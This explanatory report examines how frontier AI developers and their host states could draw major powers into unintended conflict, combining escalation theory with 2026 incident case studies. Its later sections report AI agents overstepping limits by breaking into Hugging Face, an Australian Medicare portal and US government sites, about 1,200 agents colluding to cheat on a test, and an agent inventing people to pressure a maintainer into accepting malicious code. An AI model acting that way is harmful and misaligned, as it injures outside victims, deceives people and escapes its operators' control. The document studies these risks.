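# How AI developers and the states that host them could draw major powers into unintended conflict

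## Who has privileged access and what unintended escalation is

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are trained by a small number of companies, called developers here, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI in China. A developer's staff can use a new model before the public can, and often so can a few officials and business partners, sometimes without the limits that the developer later places on everyone else. Researchers in AI governance and international security worry that this early access could help bring about a conflict between major powers that none of them wanted. A major power is a state able to fight a large war against any other, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia.

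Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are systems that pursue a task through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it did not then know whose agents they were or, as quoted in Scientific American, which model powered them. Hugging Face and OpenAI, another American company, did not speak about the break-in until around July 20, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. On July 21, OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

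For ten days, then, the agents could have belonged to a criminal gang, an intelligence service or a company. The Record reported that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI's announcement, mentions state hackers only as likely future builders of such tools, not as suspects. The attacker and the victim were both American, which helped keep the matter domestic. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its officials would have spent those ten days guessing whether the United States was attacking them.

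### The people and institutions with access

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use "exclusively for the developing organization". It draws on the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, who noted that the public knows very little about the practice. The primer acknowledges that much of its content is therefore conjecture about what developers could be doing.

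The first group with privileged access is the developer's own employees. Sometimes the whole company may use a new model, including contractors if their agreements allow it. A developer may instead limit the model to certain teams, chosen for their expertise, seniority or security clearance, or to the leadership, or even to the chief executive alone. Limiting access leaves fewer people who could misuse the model, but also fewer who could notice misuse. Stix and colleagues point out that if only the leadership had access, there would be little or no meaningful oversight. They also count AI systems as users, possibly the only ones. An agent that writes and runs code inside the company has a kind of access too, and in July 2026 agents working inside OpenAI escaped.

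A host state is a state where a developer has its headquarters or where data centres run the developer's models. The United States is OpenAI's host state because the company is based there. A country that only has the data centres is also a host state, even if its officials have never had access to the model. A rival that knows only about the data centres may wrongly assume that those officials do have access. Stix and colleagues describe two ways governments get access: the government requires it, or the developer grants it voluntarily for policy or national security purposes.

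The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models for national security risks before release, under voluntary arrangements that Delaney and Acharya (2025) described in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. They wanted the evaluations to begin earlier in a model's development, which implies that government testers were seeing models well after the developers' own staff did. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore also have AI institutes. An institute's existence does not show how early its testers see a model or how much of it they see.

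The rest of those with privileged access are selected partners. Developers invite outside "red teams" to attack a model and find its weaknesses, and have also given artists early access. The partners most relevant to conflict are those with access to cyber functions. OpenAI runs a trusted access programme for cyber defence, which it opened to Hugging Face after the July attack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A year earlier, Delaney and Acharya had argued for a similar arrangement, in which cybersecurity firms would use a new model to find and patch weaknesses in the months before attackers could get one as good. It is harder for an outsider to check that a partner uses its access only for defence, because finding a weakness takes the same skills whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

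People without authorisation may also gain access to a developer's models, so its list of authorised users is at best a lower bound on who can use them. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model, and Delaney and Acharya argue that a thief who wants to be at the frontier has to take an internal one, because public models are already months old. RAND, an American research organisation, has set out five levels of security for AI developers, from a first that keeps out hobbyists to a fifth that would withstand the world's most elite attackers. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5, Google claimed alignment with the second level. Access can also leak by accident. In July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

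### Earlier, fuller, with fewer safeguards

Stix and colleagues define privileged access as an internal group's ability and permission to use a system before the developer deploys it externally. A foreign defence ministry would want to know about that timing, but it has as much reason to ask whether the insiders' version can do more than the public one or refuses fewer requests. The primer treats those differences separately, as features of the system. Combining them with timing is more convenient for studying conflict, so here privileged access means the use of a frontier model earlier, with more capabilities or with fewer safeguards than the public has.

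Earlier access is the best documented form of privileged access. GPT-4 ran inside OpenAI for six months before its release. The company finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Delaney and Acharya also cite a 2025 OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in the most prestigious mathematics competition and that the public would not get for months. These few cases, mostly disclosed by the developers themselves, cannot establish how long the delay usually is.

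Safety testing accounts for some of the delay before a model is released. Competition may come to account for more of it, since a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a developer that keeps it from rivals. Stix and colleagues think some systems may stay internal for as long as they are in use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to a highly capable research model that existed only inside the company.

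Fuller access can mean the use of functions that a developer withholds from the public. Hugging Face lacked such access in July, when it asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the logs of the attack. Both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Beijing firm Z.ai that had no such restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machines. A trusted access programme is meant to give defenders a way around such refusals.

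Access also covers what a model can reach. Stix and colleagues distinguish three permissions that an internal system might have. It might read the company's code, including the code of its safety mechanisms. It might write new code, perhaps to train its successor. And it might run that code on the company's large computing clusters, without human review if the code comes too fast for a person to check. They add that there was no public evidence in 2025 about which permissions developers actually gave. Staff may have further power through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every request. An employee who can rewrite those instructions could direct the model to serve the employee's own interests.

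A developer normally trains its public models to refuse harmful requests and adds filters around them, but researchers inside the company also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request. Stix and colleagues speculated that there would be some pressure to keep internal safeguards weak, because safeguards often reduce what a model can do. OpenAI has since intentionally reduced the safeguards on its models for the test that led to the July attack, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Such tests have a legitimate purpose, since a developer cannot measure how well a model attacks computers if the model refuses to try. But they also make it likely that a dangerous model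 will run with the fewest limits where outsiders can see least.

### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Intensity rises when two navies that have been jamming each other's radar begin to fire. Scope widens when a third country joins, or when fighting at sea spreads to land. Strategists classify escalation mainly by what the people who caused it intended.

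Escalation is deliberate when one side intends to increase the violence. For example, a general staff that is losing a border battle might order strikes on airfields deep inside enemy territory, hoping the other side will settle. The escalation is deliberate even if the strikes fail.

Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody in authority ordered. For example, the crew of a coastal battery might think it is taking part in a simulation and launch a live missile at a passing warship. The warship's government would see the missile and have little time to find out that the launch was a mistake.

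In inadvertent escalation, someone orders an act and it is carried out as intended, but they misjudge how the other side will interpret it. Suppose that a navy hunts enemy submarines to protect its convoys and sinks one that carries nuclear missiles. The enemy's leaders could conclude that a campaign to destroy their nuclear deterrent has begun. Such misjudgements are probably more common when neither side knows how strong the other is, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that rapid progress in AI could create this uncertainty about the balance of power.

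A conflict is catalytic when a third party's actions set two powers against each other. For example, a small state might shell its neighbour, leading each state's powerful patron to send troops. Escalation is unintended in the strict sense only if those who set it off did not seek it. This example would qualify if the small state gave no thought to drawing in its patron, but not if it wanted its patron in the war, although the patrons may be equally unhappy in both cases. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats it as uncontroversial that smaller wars preceded or contributed to the most destructive great-power wars of the twentieth century, but as much less clear how large this danger is compared with more direct routes to such a war.

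One event can fit several of these categories, depending on whose decision we consider. If the July agents had entered a Chinese government network, it would have been an accident from OpenAI's point of view. If Beijing had then blamed Washington and retaliated, the crisis would have been catalytic, because neither government had taken the first step. If Washington had responded with what it meant as a limited warning, and Beijing had mistaken it for the start of an attack, the further escalation would have been inadvertent.

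### Entanglement

A company's mistake more easily becomes a matter of state when the company and the state already have close ties. Entanglement means ties that make a company or a third state part of a rivalry between major powers. A contract can create such a tie, for example when a defence ministry buys the use of a developer's models. A shared system can too: if a data centre serves banks and an air force from the same machines, an attack on one customer is an attack on both. Location can entangle a neutral country if a developer's models run there. Unclear command is also a form of entanglement. If officials advise a developer, test its models and sometimes direct its work, a rival cannot tell whether the company or the government was responsible for a given act.

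The word has an older use in nuclear strategy, where the scholar James Acton applies it to nuclear and non-nuclear forces that share systems, such as a satellite that carries orders to both. An enemy who destroys the satellite to win a conventional battle also damages the nuclear force, and may seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. In the newer sense, an attack on one target can still be interpreted in two ways, but the target's second owner is a private firm or a bystander state.

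### Five routes to a crisis

A developer's agents could attack foreign systems without anyone ordering it, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A government could blame the wrong party for an attack, or make an accusation that the accused rejects. In November 2025, China's embassy rejected Anthropic's claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind an AI-run espionage campaign, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Armed forces and intelligence services could use commercial models in their operations, where a model's error or a developer's decision might change what a commander does. A government that fears a rival's hidden lead could be tempted to launch a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises this possibility about adversaries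 of the United States. States could also quarrel over data centres or over who may use which model. One such dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, it has led to accusations that Chinese companies are stealing American capabilities.

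## How a third party can draw two powers into conflict

Strategists worried long before AI companies existed that a third party could set off a war between major powers. They called this catalytic war, after the catalyst that sets off a chemical reaction and is left unchanged by it.

During the Cold War, the most feared catalyst was a small or new nuclear power that would deliberately provoke an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling noted in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that novelists described how this might happen in more detail than analysts did. In his summary of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples and an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv. The Americans and British make threatening gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia.

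Schelling found it easy to imagine accidents and provocations, but harder to trace how they would lead to war. He wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A leader who sees an unexplained explosion has reason to attack at once only if the side that strikes first gains a great advantage. If most of a country's bombers and missiles would not survive a surprise attack, its leader might launch them for fear of losing them, and a rival who knows this might launch even sooner. If enough weapons would survive on submarines or in hardened silos, both leaders can wait for better information. Schelling therefore distinguished the risk of accidents from the risk of accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air, for example, might cause more crashes, but it would keep part of the force safe and give the government time to find out what happened.

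Most catalysts also lacked the means. Even a terrorist group that obtained a bomb would have had to make the explosion look like a superpower's work and hope that the victim retaliated before learning the truth. No catalytic nuclear war ever took place. James Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many considered the idea unworkable but argues that digital technology has made it more plausible.

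### Johnson's argument

Johnson thinks a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to draw two nuclear powers into conflict, because it can change what their leaders believe. His summary of the article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which a third party attacks two rivals at once and makes each think the other is responsible. In one of his scenarios, a group floods social media with false satellite images of a country's mobile nuclear launchers leaving their bases. The rival cannot check the images in time, its generals press for action, and it launches what it thinks is a pre-emptive strike. Johnson allows that analysts might instead expose the fakes, or that the first country might reassure its rival through a private channel.

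Johnson recounts that in 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as false. The case shows that a crude forgery can reach a minister and prompt him to make a threat, though there is no sign that either country considered using force. Johnson regards the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan as far more dangerous, and writes that it brought the two nuclear powers close to catastrophe. Terrorists had attacked across the border, the two states disputed territory, and social media carried implicit nuclear threats. He finds it easy to imagine a third party in such conditions sparking a nuclear crisis that neither government wanted.

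Johnson's third party also wants a war, whereas a developer whose agents escape would normally want to avoid one. A developer's accident is less dangerous in one respect, because nobody has planted evidence to mislead the victim and the developer can admit what happened. But few actors have reason to provoke a war deliberately, while an accident can happen to any developer that runs capable agents, including one with no interest in the rivalry between major powers.

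### From a triggering act to a war

An AI incident becomes a catalytic conflict only if the triggering act harms an important victim, the victim's government interprets the act as hostile and responds with force, and both sides then fail to de-escalate.

AI has probably changed the triggering act the most. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being ordered to, and they didn't need a nuclear weapon to do it. Most such break-ins would have little military significance, because most computers belong to people and firms that no government would fight over.

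The danger is greater where nuclear and non-nuclear systems overlap. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, give examples in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander missiles can carry either kind of warhead. An intruder in a network serving such systems might be looking for something trivial, but the officials who find the intruder have to consider that someone may be preparing to disable their nuclear forces.

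After an incident, leaders might blame the wrong party, or identify the right company but wrongly assume that its government gave the order. They might also identify the attacker but misunderstand the purpose of the attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that this could happen with AI-assisted cyberattacks on space systems that serve both conventional and nuclear weapons. Johnson expects leaders to make such errors more often in a crisis, when they already assume the worst about each other and spend less effort confirming who was responsible.

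Officials who read an intrusion as hostile can still respond with a protest, sanctions, expulsions or a cyberattack instead of military force, such as an airstrike or a missile. Schelling's point about waiting applies to the decision to use force. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) warns that new missiles, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could leave leaders fewer than ten minutes to verify a nuclear strike and choose a response. They traditionally had roughly 15 to 30. A network intrusion does not impose that deadline by itself, and becomes urgent only if officials think that missiles will follow.

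Governments can stop even after a first exchange of fire. Schelling proposed that a country should quickly tell its rival that an accident has occurred, make clear that it knows the event was an accident, and ask the rival to sit still. He also saw that standing down is difficult once both sides have put their forces on alert, because whichever does so first is exposed to attack. An AI incident adds another obstacle, because a government cannot vouch for a company's agents until it knows what they have done. In July, even Hugging Face and OpenAI did not speak to each other for more than a week after the break-in began.

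### Putting numbers on the chain

A chain like this can be written as a multiplication, because a failure at any link stops the process. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang do so in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which they published in August 2026. They wrote their model for civil wars, proxy wars and other wars that involve lesser powers, and they did not apply it to AI incidents:

conflict rate × great-power involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

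The conflict rate is how often smaller wars occur. The involvement rate is the share of those wars that great powers join on opposing sides, and the escalation rate is the share of the wars they join in which their involvement creates pressure towards a direct clash. The last term is the share of those escalating wars in which nobody relieves that pressure. The paper calls the product a probability, but because the conflict rate is a number of wars per year, the product is an expected number of great-power conflicts per year.

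The same structure fits AI incidents if an incident replaces the smaller war and great-power involvement is split into two steps. The values below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Factor in the original model | Adapted to AI incidents | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict rate | Serious AI incidents per year | 20 |
| Great-power involvement rate | Share that strike a rival power's sensitive systems | 0.05 |
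| Great-power involvement rate | Share of those that the rival reads as a state's act | 0.3 |
| Escalation rate | Share of those that the rival answers with force | 0.05 |
| 1 − de-escalation rate | Share of those that the governments fail to calm | 0.5 |

If there are twenty incidents a year and one in twenty hits a sensitive system, there is one such hit a year. If the rival reads 30 per cent of these hits as a state's act, that makes 0.3 a year, and if it responds with force to 5 per cent of those, it does so 0.015 times a year. If governments fail to calm half of these cases, the result is 0.0075 expected conflicts a year, or one every 133 years. If the rate stayed constant and incidents were independent, the chance of at least one conflict in a decade would be about 7 per cent.

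If the number of incidents rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the expected number of conflicts would also rise tenfold, to 0.075 a year, or one every 13 years. The chance of at least one in a decade would be about 53 per cent. A risk that looks remote at today's rate could become serious just because companies run many more agents, even if each incident is no more likely to start a conflict than before.

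The other factors would probably not stay the same. Officials who deal with 200 incidents a year might come to treat them as a nuisance, as they do ordinary computer crime. If the share they attributed to a state fell from 0.3 to 0.03, that would cancel the whole increase. But a dozen break-ins in one week might look like a coordinated campaign even if unrelated faults caused them.

AI could also change the remaining factors. More agents with access to government and military suppliers' networks would raise the share of incidents that touch something sensitive. Unclear authorship could raise the share that a rival reads as hostile. Of the factors in their own model, Kempkey and her co-authors think AI is somewhat likely to increase great-power involvement and escalation. They think it is also somewhat likely to weaken de-escalation, because false information makes it harder for governments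 to talk in a crisis. They also think better early warning and communication could offset or even reverse the effect on de-escalation, and that the overall increase in risk may be small.

An annual average also hides when and where the incidents happen. Suppose two powers are already in a military standoff, during which the chance of a hostile reading is 0.6, of a forceful answer 0.3 and of failing to calm things down 0.8. A single strike on a sensitive system would then carry a 14 per cent chance of conflict, compared with 0.75 per cent using the values in the table. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* recommends applying the model to particular pairs of states, because research on long-running rivalries finds that about 5 per cent of pairs account for a disproportionate share of international conflicts and wars.

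### What the Cold War's missing war can prove

The Cold War is an awkward case for the original model because it produced dozens of proxy conflicts, none of which led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The paper that introduced the model takes this seriously, and argues that the pressure to escalate was often high but that governments managed it, sometimes barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending allies, the political scientist Paul Huth found that the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating 41.4 per cent of the time.

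According to this account, four things saved the superpowers: channels of communication built up over decades, hours to decide, some distance between patrons and the proxies they armed, and a shared understanding of which acts risked nuclear war. By the same account, they would probably not all survive in conflicts that rely on AI.

The explanation is plausible, but the absence of war cannot confirm it. A product close to zero shows that at least one factor was small, but not which one. Perhaps governments were skilled at calming crises, or perhaps they seldom came near to using force against each other and so had less to calm. The false alarms fit either reading, since officers dismissed every one. The count of zero also depends on what qualifies as a great-power war. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea, in a war that began between two Korean governments. Including that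 war would make the record look much worse.

### Why cyber operations have seldom led to force

Cyber operations are a closer comparison to AI incidents than proxy wars are, and their record is reassuring. States have broken into each other's networks for decades, so if misread intrusions often led to military force, there would be many examples by now.

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness surveyed cyber incidents between rival states, and the responses to them, from 2000 to 2014. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) report in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that, in this survey, rivals tended to respond only to less severe incidents, usually in kind and within one step of the original attack's severity, and that most of these responses did not escalate the dispute. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* likewise concludes from decades of research that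 digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation.

Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state had responded to an adversary's cyber operations with military force. The United States killed members of the Islamic State in a drone campaign in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas cyber operatives in 2019. In both cases the target was a non-state group with limited ability to hit back, and the wider conflict did not escalate.

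In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used a survey experiment to ask Americans how their country should respond to attacks by different means. People were more reluctant to support escalation after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the effects were the same. This suggests that the means of attack matters as well as the damage, although survey respondents are under much less pressure than a president in a crisis.

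Borghard and Lonergan explain the record with four features of cyber operations. One is that a state may lack a usable cyberweapon when it wants to retaliate, because it must first find a way into the target and write software that works there. Planners at US Cyber Command estimated in 2009 and 2010 that the first 90 per cent of the work was finding and fixing on a target, whether the aim was spying, defence or attack. General Paul Nakasone, then its head, said in 2019 that the command's cyber capabilities rarely lasted six months. These delays interrupt an exchange of attacks and give both governments time to think.

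The effects of cyber operations have also been limited. The 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies cut off electricity to 225,000 customers for several hours. NotPetya, malicious software that spread through multinational companies in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, but no victim state treated it as an act of war. By 2019, more than 30 years of recorded cyber operations had directly caused no reported deaths.

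States have reasons to hold back. A cyberattack reveals the secret access that made it possible, which the attacker might prefer to keep for spying. And since a cyberattack usually does less harm than a bomb, leaders feel little public pressure to respond to one with bombs. Borghard and Lonergan offer these explanations as hypotheses for further research, so there is stronger evidence that states have shown restraint than there is for why. In *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, Lonergan goes further, arguing that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it.

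This evidence is most relevant to the fourth number in the table, the 0.05 chance that a rival answers with force. Suppose researchers had a list of 200 intrusions that governments blamed on rival states, and none had led to military force. A standard statistical rule estimates the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no such cases by dividing three by the number of intrusions. That gives 1.5 per cent, well below the 5 per cent in the example. Using 1.5 per cent would reduce the expected number of conflicts to 0.00225 a year, or one every 444 years. With ten times as many incidents, the rate would be one every 44 years.

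### How far AI incidents fall outside the record

The calculation depends on the assumption that future AI incidents will resemble past cyber operations. The reasons to doubt this are stronger for some parts of the chain than for others.

If AI agents can find and enter a target in days, the long preparation that Borghard and Lonergan describe will no longer slow an exchange of attacks as much. But faster cyberweapons might also make military force less likely. In the most dangerous case that Borghard and Lonergan identify, a government with high stakes in a dispute wants to escalate, has no suitable cyberweapon, and uses missiles or aircraft instead. A government with capable agents would have more ways to retaliate without military force.

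Past operations needed skilled people, who were scarce. A developer can run many copies of an agent at once, so the number of incidents and the number of networks affected could grow quickly. A large rise would make past operations a less reliable guide even if the average incident stayed mild, because the number of severe incidents could also rise, and there have been too few of those to show much about how states respond.

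The effect of not knowing who launched an attack is harder to judge. Borghard and Lonergan think that slow attribution helps to keep the peace, because a government that needs weeks to identify its attacker has weeks to cool down. Johnson expects leaders in a crisis to act before they are sure. Both could be right, the first view for a government that can wait and the second for one that fears an imminent attack. AI adds the possibility that no government ordered the attack. Many of the reasons for restraint in the record come from the attacker's side, where officials weigh the value of keeping a foothold secret against the value of using it. No official makes that calculation when an AI agent attacks without orders. The victim's reasons for restraint would remain, including the limited damage and the consequences of starting a war.

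*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) argues that any new escalation risk from cyber operations would be most likely to appear in a crisis between the United States and China. In calmer periods, political and strategic considerations can outweigh any incentive to use force that an intrusion creates. A record averaged over many ordinary years could therefore be accurate and still understate the risk of escalation during a confrontation over Taiwan.

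The claim that AI incidents fall outside the historical record is most convincing about how many there will be and how quickly they will spread, and much less convincing about military retaliation. More or faster incidents don't make a mild intrusion worth a war, and a government with survivable nuclear forces still has time to investigate. In the table's terms, a tenfold rise in incidents would be offset if the chance of a forceful response to each were 0.005 instead of 0.05, and past restraint between major powers makes a figure that low quite possible. That figure would be harder to defend for an incident that killed people, or one that disabled part of a nuclear warning system while the two powers' forces were already on alert.

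## Attacks by developers' AI agents that no one ordered

These attacks usually begin when a developer's staff give a capable agent a task, often with some of its safeguards switched off. When the agent cannot finish the task by the intended means, it tries others and breaks into someone else's computers. Nobody at the developer told it to do this, and for a while nobody there may know that it has. The victim's security staff see an intrusion but may not be able to tell from the logs which developer or country it came from.

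Several developers and one government institute reported in 2026 that AI agents had carried out attacks no one ordered. The victims included companies, volunteer programmers and the governments of the United States and Australia.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing how well its models could attack software. The test used a set of problems called ExploitGym, and the agents went looking for the solutions, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late September that the attack was still the most severe event the company had found.

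According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 server instances at Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and staff messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first announcement that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. The known damage was the theft of private data and credentials, plus the work of cleaning up.

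Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working alone used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack gained them nothing, because most already had the answers they needed. They continued because they believed the scoring software also checked how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

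A victim would find it hard to guess that the intruders were AI agents trying to satisfy an examiner that did not exist. An analyst who saw hundreds of coordinated intruders taking source code and passwords would reasonably suspect an intelligence service.

### Government systems in Australia and the United States

An OpenAI agent had already broken into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, in June, but Australian officials did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It broke into the portal after trying and failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

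The agent read public and non-public files on the portal's server, including parts of the portal's program files and settings, and left a small test file there. The portal mainly holds spending statistics, and OpenAI and the Australian government say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Investigators also looked into three other systems that the agent might have touched, two of which belong to state governments, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

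OpenAI's agents also behaved unexpectedly on American federal websites during the summer. They collected public information from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted some of it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that they also used login credentials they had found online to reach public Census Bureau data. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the agents found such credentials at the Education Department instead.

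Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found evidence that agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reported that Transluce also found unexpected activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites in five states. The lab could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI.

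These cases vary in seriousness. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* rightly distinguishes between reading a public page, using a credential left exposed, and trying to exploit a security weakness. Only the Medicare case involves both a government victim and a confirmed break-in, and it is reportedly the first of its kind anywhere.

### Other developers and a government tester

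By early August Anthropic had disclosed an incident of its own and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the field needed stronger, shared standards for building and securing test environments. The Inquirer also reports that Meta staff told a model to hack a fictitious company inside a test environment, and that the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. CNN lists Google among the companies that have reported similar behaviour, but gives no details. OpenAI later disclosed that on July 29 Irregular, a firm that tests models for it, had informed it of another incident during a hacking exercise.

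In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after their release, operated the agents. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, both common practice in such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

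In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

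In these attacks, British civil servants had set the task, opened the internet connection and disabled the filters, but they had not chosen the targets. An investigator who traced the attacks would have found a British government computer and could naturally have concluded that Britain was behind them, which would have been partly correct. An observer in Moscow or Beijing could not have seen from outside whether the civil servants had chosen the targets.

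### How long the victims waited

| Case | Agents acted | Operator knew | Victim told | Time from act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | 84 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Live-internet tests (AISI) | July 25–28 | July 28 | By early August | About two weeks at most |
| US federal websites (OpenAI) | Summer | During a review that followed the July attack | By September 26 | Unclear |

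The Medicare figure uses the dates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), which mix two time zones. The break-in happened early on June 19 Australian time, so the delay by Australian dates was 83 days. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 of those days to record the incident, which it found in a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia.

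Even then, the warning moved slowly through the government. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed on September 15 that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email, about three months after the break-in.

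When OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack depends on what counts as discovery. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. All of these signs came before the attack, so OpenAI had evidence that its agents were dangerous but could not yet have known whom they would attack.

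On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert exposed new activity inside OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. They learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

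In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI credited its own security team with finding the anomalous activity. A group of US state attorneys general (2026) stressed in a letter to the company that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its products were responsible. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI noticed misbehaviour in its own systems without help but needed Hugging Face's information to confirm that it was the attacker. July 20 is therefore the best date for the table.

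Some incidents have become public only because outsiders found them. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and that the company did not discuss this publicly until Reuters reported it. OpenAI then acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was preparing a disclosure framework, and OpenAI introduced one later in September.

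Future delays could be longer if developers find it harder to see what their agents are doing. Investigators often rely on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

### Why delay matters more than damage

None of these incidents did enough damage to justify a war. But a government that finds an intruder in its network has to decide what to do before it knows how much damage was done. If the developer explained early what its agent had done, officials would know the extent of the intrusion, or at least have an account to check.

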